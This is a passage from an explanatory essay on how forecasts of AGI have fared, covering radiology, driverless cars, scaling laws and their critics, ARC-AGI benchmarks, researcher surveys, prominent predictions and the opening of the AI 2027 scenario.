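He was roughly right about some narrow tasks. In 2020 Google researchers reported a network that read mammograms more accurately than the radiologists it was compared with. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, published in 2023, software helped decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Screening with the software cut the reading workload by 44% and found at least as many cancers as screening without it, but a radiologist still looked at every case.

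Hinton's advice about training was wrong. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic had about 55% more radiologists than in 2016. He told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Most radiology programs are designed to detect one kind of abnormality in one kind of scan, while a radiologist has to notice any abnormality, choose further tests, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. Brooks's distinction between performance and competence applies here. Demand for scans also kept rising, so reading them faster did not necessarily reduce the number of radiologists needed.

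### Driverless cars

Companies made even bolder promises about self-driving cars. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to ride in them within five years. In December 2015, Elon Musk expected complete autonomy within about two years, and in 2019 he promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. Ford planned to have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service by 2021.

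The predictions for self-driving cars were all too early. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in the suburbs of Phoenix. Ford gave up on its plan for driverless cars in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Tesla started carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the front seat.

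Ordinary driving was never the main difficulty. Dangerous situations are rare and varied, so a car can drive well for a long time without encountering the one it can't handle. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how much driving it would take to prove that a car was safe. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If a driverless car has the same rate r, its chance of covering N miles without one is

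P = e⁻ʳᴺ

For this to be as low as 5%, rN has to be about 3, which makes N roughly 275 million miles. A company that wants to be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers would need to drive that many miles without a death. Waymo's driverless cars passed 100 million miles in 2025.

Some sceptics underestimated progress. In January 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within part of a major American city, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, and by spring 2025 it was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week across several cities. Brooks objects that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck. That matters when counting jobs, but passengers had the service eight years before the earliest date he had predicted.

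### Single tasks from the 2016 survey

Grace's team also asked about 32 specific tasks, and the combined forecasts gave 20 of them an even chance within ten years, so by 2026. For some of the 32 the outcome is reasonably clear, as it is for truck driving, which the team asked about separately:

| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, outside the tournament |
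| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Missed; robots shown in 2024 and 2025 could fold clothes, but slowly |
| Beat the best players of *StarCraft II* | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the very best |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 games of the usual test in 2020 |
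| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in an American history exam that includes essays in 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | The company Aurora began driverless deliveries on one Texas route in 2025 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems in 2025; the best student had scored 90 |

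An even-chance date is the year by which a task is judged as likely as not to have been done, so if the forecasts were well calibrated, about half the tasks should be done by their dates. More than half of the tasks in the table were done early, but they are not a random sample, and success is easier to recognise in an exam or a game than in telephone banking, which was also among the 32 tasks.

The errors were largest in mathematics. Respondents expected a machine to fold laundry about 28 years before one could match the best Putnam contestants, but the Putnam milestone came first. They gave AI an even chance of producing original, publishable mathematics research only by 2059, yet AI systems were already proving some new theorems by 2026. DeepSeek's Putnam result is weakened by the fact that the 2024 problems had been public for months, but the forecast was off by 25 years, so doubts about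 one exam make little difference.

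## How scaling became an argument for near-term AGI, 2017–2026

The DeepSeek model that matched the best Putnam contestants was a large language model, built on a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, a year after the survey. Until then, people who thought AGI was near had mostly pointed to examples such as AlphaGo. Researchers then found that language models' errors fell at a steady rate as the models grew, and later that the tasks the models could complete grew longer at a steady rate too. Forecasters could extend these trends to predict a date for AGI, which they couldn't do with a single victory at Go.

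### The transformer and next-word prediction

The translation networks of 2014 and 2016 read a sentence one word at a time. Each step had to wait for the one before, so a graphics card couldn't work on the whole sentence at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention mechanism and dropped the word-by-word processing. In their design, the transformer, each word has three lists of numbers, known as its query, key and value. To update word i, a layer multiplies its query q by the key k of every word j and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

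αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. The updated word is the average of all the values, using these weights. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", a trained layer can give *trophy* a large weight when updating *it*. A transformer scored 41.8 BLEU on English-to-French translation after three and a half days of training on eight graphics cards, compared with 34.8 for the five networks of 2014.

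A language model is usually a transformer that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in ordinary text. Nobody has to label the examples, because the next token in the text is the answer. Good predictions require many kinds of knowledge, such as a fact to continue "the capital of Australia is" and some arithmetic to continue "37 + 45 =".

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters (weights and biases). It could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. DeepMind had needed to train a separate network for each Atari game. A single trained network could now do many tasks, which strengthened the claim that one learning method works in many fields.

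### What a tenfold increase buys

A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss of a language model depends on its size. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With enough data and training, a model with N parameters has a loss of about

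L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This gives a loss of 2.38 for a billion parameters and 1.99 for 10 billion. Every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a reduction of 16%. In this example, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from about 9% to 14%. Ten times as much data lowers the loss by 20%, and ten times as much computation, used in the best way, lowers it by 11%.

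The returns from scaling diminish quickly. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or a million times as much computation. But the improvement was predictable. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the exact shape of the network made little difference. A company could train some small models, draw a line through the results and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

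Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to end, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A mistake about data made their equations contradict each other at about a trillion parameters and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, though this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They expected the laws to fail by then. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations according to the research organisation Epoch AI, and models were still improving.

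### The 2022 correction

Kaplan and colleagues advised that a laboratory with ten times the computation should use a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Laboratories followed this advice and trained ever larger models on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase in computation.

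Hoffmann's team traced its disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the way training steps shrink over time. A model does best if its steps become small just as its data run out. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run and taken some losses from midway through, when the steps were still large. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also very small.

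Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss into three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of text itself, the second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. With the fitted values, the second term is about 0.05 and the third about 0.25 for DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind then used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, so its total loss is lower. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

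*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found implausibly narrow confidence intervals in one of the original paper's three estimates, but a new fit still supported increasing model size and training data at roughly equal rates. The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. This uses training compute inefficiently, but a small model costs less to run for millions of users.

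The general form of the law held up, but its most practical recommendation was wrong for two years, during which companies spent millions following it. This is a good reason to be careful when extrapolating far beyond the measured range.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, had already made a historical argument for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a more general method that uses search or learning overtakes it as computers get cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

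A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolution, the basis of the best vision networks, was itself human knowledge, since people had built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. People also designed the networks and prepared their training data. Brooks thought Sutton had only moved the human work elsewhere and ignored the cost of the extra computation. According to KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020), the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson raised a similar objection.

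Later results support both Sutton and Brooks. As Sutton would expect, transformers without convolution overtook convolutional networks at image recognition. They did so only after training on far more than ImageNet's million or so pictures, which fits Brooks's view. Human ingenuity also saved a lot of computation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Computing power that doubles every two years grows only about 11-fold in that time. Still, most of these savings came from better general methods rather than from the kind of knowledge Sutton objected to, such as facts about cats or ladles.

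Sutton's history is selective because it includes only cases where relying on computation eventually worked. DARPA's planners in the 1980s also expected faster computers to make their methods work, and were disappointed. Sutton could answer that expert systems were the wrong kind of method, but then his lesson is useful for forecasting only if people can identify the right kind in advance. He doesn't think language models are the right kind, and called them a dead end in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel's summary of the argument, they can't learn on the job, and no amount of scaling will fix that without a new design. The bitter lesson may therefore be true and still be of little use in predicting whether today's models will become AGI.

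### From the brain's computation to a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to turn computation into a date. She forecast "transformative AI", with effects comparable to the industrial revolution. Her method had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. A typical figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second, but estimates vary by several orders of magnitude.
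2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a machine of that power. A billion seconds of human life, about 32 years, gives 10²⁴ operations. The evolution of all nervous systems gives roughly 10⁴¹. Cotra put most of the weight on estimates in between, which she based on how much training neural networks need as they grow.
3. Forecast the price of computation, the efficiency of training methods and the largest budget anyone would pay, and find the year when the training becomes affordable.

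This was an improvement on Hans Moravec's forecasts, which estimated only when a computer would match the brain's speed, not how anyone would train it. But the answer depends heavily on uncertain numbers. If training needs a million times as much computation as GPT-3 used, and the effective supply, including better methods, grows tenfold a year, it takes 6 years to reach that level. If the supply only doubles each year, it takes 20. If the requirement is a thousand times higher, the two answers rise to 9 and 30 years.

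Even the growth of computation was hard to measure. OpenAI estimated that it doubled every 3.4 months, but Sevilla and colleagues found that it doubled only every 9.9 months among the largest models from 2015 to 2022. Over five years, the first rate multiplies computation by about 200,000 and the second by 67. Another analyst thought growth had nearly stalled, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Computation is now estimated to have grown about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Shah and colleagues also cite an estimate that, about every eight months, better methods halved the computation language models needed.

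Cotra's median was 2052, and two years later she moved it to 2040. Sarma and colleagues object that she assumed brain-scale computation would produce AGI without showing that it would. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the computation of a human lifetime, and the model did not transform the economy, though Cotra had given little weight to the estimate based on a human lifetime. Her method is more useful for seeing which assumptions lead to early or late dates than for choosing a year.

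### Counting in hours of human work

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed a measure that does not depend on estimates about the brain. Its researchers timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and fitted a curve relating each system's success rate to the time people needed. The system's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though the system itself may take much more or less time.

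Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth then seems to have sped up. METR's estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling every four and a half months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

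To extend the trend, let H be today's horizon, T the target and m the doubling time in months. The wait is then

m × log₂(T/H)

From 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. Starting from February 2026, the two rates give these dates:

| Task length | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | February 2027 | September 2026 |
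| Working month (167 hours) | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | May 2030 | July 2028 |

The slower and faster rates give projected dates five months apart for a week's work and almost two years apart for a year's work. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays those dates by about 16 months at the slower rate and 9 at the faster one, because METR's horizons for 80% success are roughly a fifth as long.

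METR can't yet say whether the earliest date in the table was right. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warns that its current tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs, and a program can usually check the results. A system that could do a year of such work might still be bad at running a hospital ward or settling a dispute between colleagues.

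### Does a lower loss mean more ability?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the case for continued progress into three claims: computation, data and better methods have driven progress so far, all three can plausibly keep growing until 2030, and this growth will continue to make AI more capable. They consider the first claim strongly supported but see only "reasonable support" for the third, the one most critics dispute.

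The scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, as measured by its loss, rather than how well it does the tasks people pay for. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still had to check whether a lower loss led to better performance on real tasks. They also suspected that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. GPT-3 soon provided an example. Its 13-billion-parameter version solved two-digit addition problems only about half the time, while the full version almost always solved them.

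Sudden jumps in a model's performance can come from the way people score a task. If an answer needs ten steps and each is right 80% of the time, the whole answer is right only 11% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. The model has improved steadily, but someone who marks only the final answer sees it go from failing to passing. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). By the same arithmetic, a modest change in the error rate can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can do. A model that fails 1% of steps, and never recovers, has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If it fails 0.1% of steps, it has the same chance of completing 693.

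Overall performance has followed computation fairly closely. Scores on MMLU rose from 44% for GPT-3 to over 86% for several models in 2024, compared with an estimated 90% or so for experts. Some of this gain may not reflect greater ability, because test questions can end up in the training text and companies have an incentive to train for well-known tests. But memorised exam answers can't easily explain the rise in METR's time horizons. So far, models with lower loss have been more capable, though nobody can predict from the loss alone which abilities will come next.

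### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus thought the improvement would stop before it reached general intelligence. His *Deep Learning* (2018) listed the weaknesses of deep networks. He went further in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. There he argued that the scaling laws measured word prediction rather than comprehension, that they were observations and not laws of nature, and that larger models still made things up. He still wanted to combine networks with explicit symbols.

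Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, which was much better than GPT-3 at almost everything. In late 2024, however, journalists reported that several laboratories were disappointed with their newest and largest models, and Marcus claimed he had been right.

By then OpenAI had found another way to use computation. It used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model, released in September 2024, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, and its accuracy rose with the time it spent on each problem. AlphaGo had similarly benefited from extra search during a game.

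Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, takes a position between the two sides. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. If he is right, larger models alone were not enough, but the field can still find new methods.

Marcus was wrong in 2022 to expect progress to stall. His complaint about reliability has held up better, since language models still state falsehoods with confidence. Some of the best remedies, such as letting a model run code or check a proof in Lean, use the symbolic tools he recommended. In 2020 his opponents used "scaling" to mean larger models and more text, but they now also use it for longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. The power laws of 2020 don't cover these newer kinds of scaling, so they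 can't be used to predict how long the gains will last.

### Chollet's demand for new tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the creator of Keras, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. By that definition, a person who learns a card game in ten minutes shows more intelligence than a program that needs a million games to learn it.

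His benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, each showing a grid before and after a change, then works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. One puzzle might require filling every enclosed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help much. GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years later GPT-4o scored only about 5%.

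These results were good evidence against the idea that language models would learn to handle new problems just by getting larger. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, but the test puzzles were different. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle.

Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation had meanwhile made harder versions. ARC-AGI-3, which they released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, while the best AI system at release scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July.

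On the same day in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, passes the model each new screen and helps it keep track of what has happened. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The higher score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

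OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The Next Web disputed this in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with Opus 5, because both used the same software. The higher score is useful for judging what a complete AI product can do, provided that the memory features are general and not designed for these games. With either score, the best result rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months, so ARC-AGI-3 no longer supports the claim that these systems can't cope with unfamiliar tasks.

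The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This test is fair but demanding, because critics can keep looking for weak spots. AI systems took five years to do well on his first benchmark and about half a year on his third. This suggests that weak spots are getting harder to find, or that companies have become better at training for this kind of puzzle.

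### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun accepts deep learning but thinks language models are the wrong kind of network for human-level intelligence. In Sarma and colleagues' summary, he argues that they lack a model of how the world works, a connection to the senses, and the ability to plan.

He supports the second point by comparing children with language models. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of 2024. Most of what a child knows about falling cups and closed doors is not in any book. The number is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly everything in one moment of vision repeats the moment before, and people who are born blind become just as intelligent as anyone else.

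LeCun also argued that a model that writes one token at a time will drift into error. If each token has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right only about 0.004% of the time. This calculation holds only if mistakes are permanent, but models such as o1 often notice an error in their reasoning and go back. Systems that complete software tasks lasting several hours write many thousands of tokens, so their chance of an uncorrected mistake must be far below 1% per token.

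In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether predicting text can produce a model of a world. They trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network was never shown a board, but they could read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. When they altered those numbers, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This disproves the general claim that next-token prediction can't produce a world model, but Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, while everyday settings such as a kitchen are much less orderly.

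LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture. A model that predicts a video of a road pixel by pixel has to predict how every leaf moves. His design predicts a simplified description of the next scene, which can leave out the leaves and keep the cars. Nobody has yet used it to build a system with the breadth of the leading language models. The slow progress of household robots fits his argument, but it is weaker evidence against predictions of AGI that define it as mental work only.

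### Data, power and money

The trends also depend on inputs that can't grow for ever. A fourfold increase in computation every year is faster than the growth of mobile phones or solar power at their peaks. Shah and colleagues rely on a 2024 study in which Epoch AI examined whether this growth could continue until 2030. If it did, the largest training run by then would use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. Epoch AI considered the supply of electricity, chips and data, and the minimum time that each training step takes, and concluded that none of them would prevent growth from continuing at this rate until 2030.

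Data looks like the tightest of these limits. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs about 40 trillion parameters and 800 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expected images, video and artificial data to make up the difference. Artificial data works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to produce for subjects such as history or management, where answers can't be checked automatically.

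The electricity supply has kept up so far. The study projected that a training run in 2030 would need a site with 1 to 5 gigawatts of power. By September 2026, the largest AI data centre in operation already had about 0.95 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

Money is the easiest limit to calculate. The cost of training the leading models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost $8 billion in five years and more than $600 billion in ten. Investors might pay $8 billion, since Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres. They would pay more than $600 billion for a single run only if they expected AI to replace a large part of human work, which accounts for more than half of global income.

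The growth in computation can probably continue for several more years, but not for decades. This is one reason forecasts based on scaling give so much weight to the years around 2030. If AGI has not arrived by the time spending levels off, further progress will depend more on better methods, and there is no comparable trend from which to predict how fast those will come.

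## How forecast dates moved, 2020–2026

Between 2020 and 2026, most published forecast dates for AGI moved much earlier. The largest shift came around the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, and some forecasters moved their dates later again after the summer of 2025. Sarma and colleagues think the overall shift is more significant because surveys, prediction sites and forecasting models based on computation all show it. But these methods are not fully independent, since forecasters read each other's work and react to the same new AI models.

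### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace, repeated its 2016 survey of AI researchers three times. It kept the same strict definition of HLMI, which covers every task. The latest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The dates below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and, for the latest round, from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report:

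| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Years away | Even chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between the first two surveys and by 18 years over the next two and a half years. A change in the sample probably doesn't explain the larger shift. In 2023 Grace's team added researchers from four more publication venues, but the added researchers' opinions were similar to the original group's.

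The time the researchers expect it to take to reach human-level AI has fallen by more than half since 2016. Their answers no longer fit forecasters' reputation for always putting it about 30 years away. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, calls this habit Platt's law and suggests it is tempting because 30 years is soon enough to interest an audience and late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired.

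The dates are much less reliable than the direction. As in 2016, respondents asked for a year gave earlier forecasts than those asked for a probability. In 2023 the first group put an even chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference comes entirely from the form of the question and is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift was still real, since even the format that produced later dates gave an earlier date in 2023 than both formats combined had given in 2022.

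The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour, still 56 years in 2024, is probably a framing effect too. Grace and her colleagues say they don't know the cause. They mention that the question about full automation came after questions about particular occupations, and that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Alexander adds that many respondents build vision programs or robot arms and may never have thought about either question. People who make up an answer on the spot are easily influenced by the wording of the question.

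Turning the answers into a single date also requires judgement, both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves, the two steps that Adamczewski (2024) distinguishes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Suppose that two people are sure HLMI will arrive in 2030 and a third is sure it will arrive in 2100. Averaging their probabilities, as Grace's team does, gives a two-thirds chance by 2030, so the date for a 50% chance is 2030. Averaging their dates gives 2053.

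AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 survey, and only about 10% replied. The sample also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it was drawn from. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the result as "sooner than we thought", but the respondents answered before most of the recent growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, so their forecasts may well be earlier now.

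### Other panels, other questions

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society in the field, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. It had surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The AAAI did not ask when AGI would arrive, though sceptics often cite this figure as evidence that it is far away. A respondent could believe that an important idea is missing and still expect a researcher to find it soon.

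In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These groups make up 66% of the sample, yet 52.4% of respondents said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views. The sample is too small to show much about researchers in general, and the survey's definition of AGI is far easier to meet than that of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

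The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on the panel's answers from April and May 2026, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert date was 2050 and the median superforecaster date was 2047. The panel gave that assumption an 80% chance, so a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under it is about a 40% chance overall.

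These forecasts are more cautious than the AI Impacts survey, even though the target leaves out physical work. They are also forecasts of what most panellists will agree has happened, which may differ from what happens. The institute had reported an earlier result as a 23% probability that AI would follow a "rapid" scenario, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed it. Critics persuaded the institute to reword the result, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

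Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a track record, has two popular questions on AGI. The easier one requires a single system that can do well on an American college entrance exam, resolve ambiguous sentences, learn a difficult video game and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The harder one also requires expert knowledge, programming and the ability to assemble a physical model. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of this kind went from about 50 years away to about five years away by 2025. Both dates then moved later. On 26 July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for the easier system, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, based on about 1,900.

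The move may reflect the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovene version of Lovely's article for MIT Technology Review, describes a model that set benchmark records but struck many users as a step backwards. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, said that the idea of imminent AGI had effectively been proved wrong. One poor launch could not prove that, and benchmark scores continued to rise. The delay may also have arisen because the easier question requires a particular kind of Turing test, modelled on a contest that no longer takes place. A system might be good enough to pass for some time before anyone tests it properly.

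### What prominent people predicted

Individual forecasts get more attention than surveys, but many are too vague to score:

| Forecaster | Date made | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | Missed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | Open until 2043 |
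| Musk | March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single person in 2025 | Missed; in January 2026 he gave the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | June 2024 | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | Open |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days" | Open; 3,000 days run out in December 2032 |
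| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | October 2024 | AI better than Nobel prizewinners in most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026" | Open; Anthropic later said late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI | October 2025 | AGI is about a decade away | Open |

Hinton's revision was the most influential because he had spent his career on neural networks and had previously expected AGI to take 30 to 50 years or longer. He also left Google so that he could speak freely. He had come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains. Thousands of copies of a network can each study different material and then combine what they learn by averaging their weight changes, while people have to explain things to each other in words. This is a good reason to expect machines to overtake people eventually, but it doesn't lead to a particular date, and Hinton gave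 a wide range.

Aschenbrenner made a more detailed argument in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that computation and better methods would each bring about a threefold improvement a year, or roughly a 10,000-fold improvement together over four years. A similar increase had separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, and he compared those models to a preschooler and a bright high-school student. He argued that another such jump, with better tools for using the models, would produce something like an AI researcher by 2027. Measured trends support his estimates of computation but not his comparison with schoolchildren. GPT-4 could recall far more facts than any high-school student but was worse than most of them at learning something new, so it is unclear what the next step on this scale should look like.

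Karpathy expected slower progress because of his experience at Tesla, where he led computer vision for self-driving cars. He found that each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about the same amount of work. If each takes two years, a system that works 90% of the time in a demonstration is still six years from 99.99%. This reasoning applies best to jobs where mistakes are serious and hard to undo. A programmer can test a model's code and ask it to try again, which may be why AI has advanced faster in programming than it did in driving.

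Company leaders have also made forecasts with nearer deadlines. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers, but not of the software industry as a whole. His original statement didn't specify whose code he meant, so he and his critics could disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

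OpenAI has set clearer targets. In October 2025 Altman announced that it aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it had reached the first target. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help, so whether OpenAI met its first deadline depends on how much help an intern is allowed.

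### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others. It tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This system can do all the programming for AI research faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineers. It speeds up the research that produces its successors, which by the end of the year are far more capable than people at almost everything.

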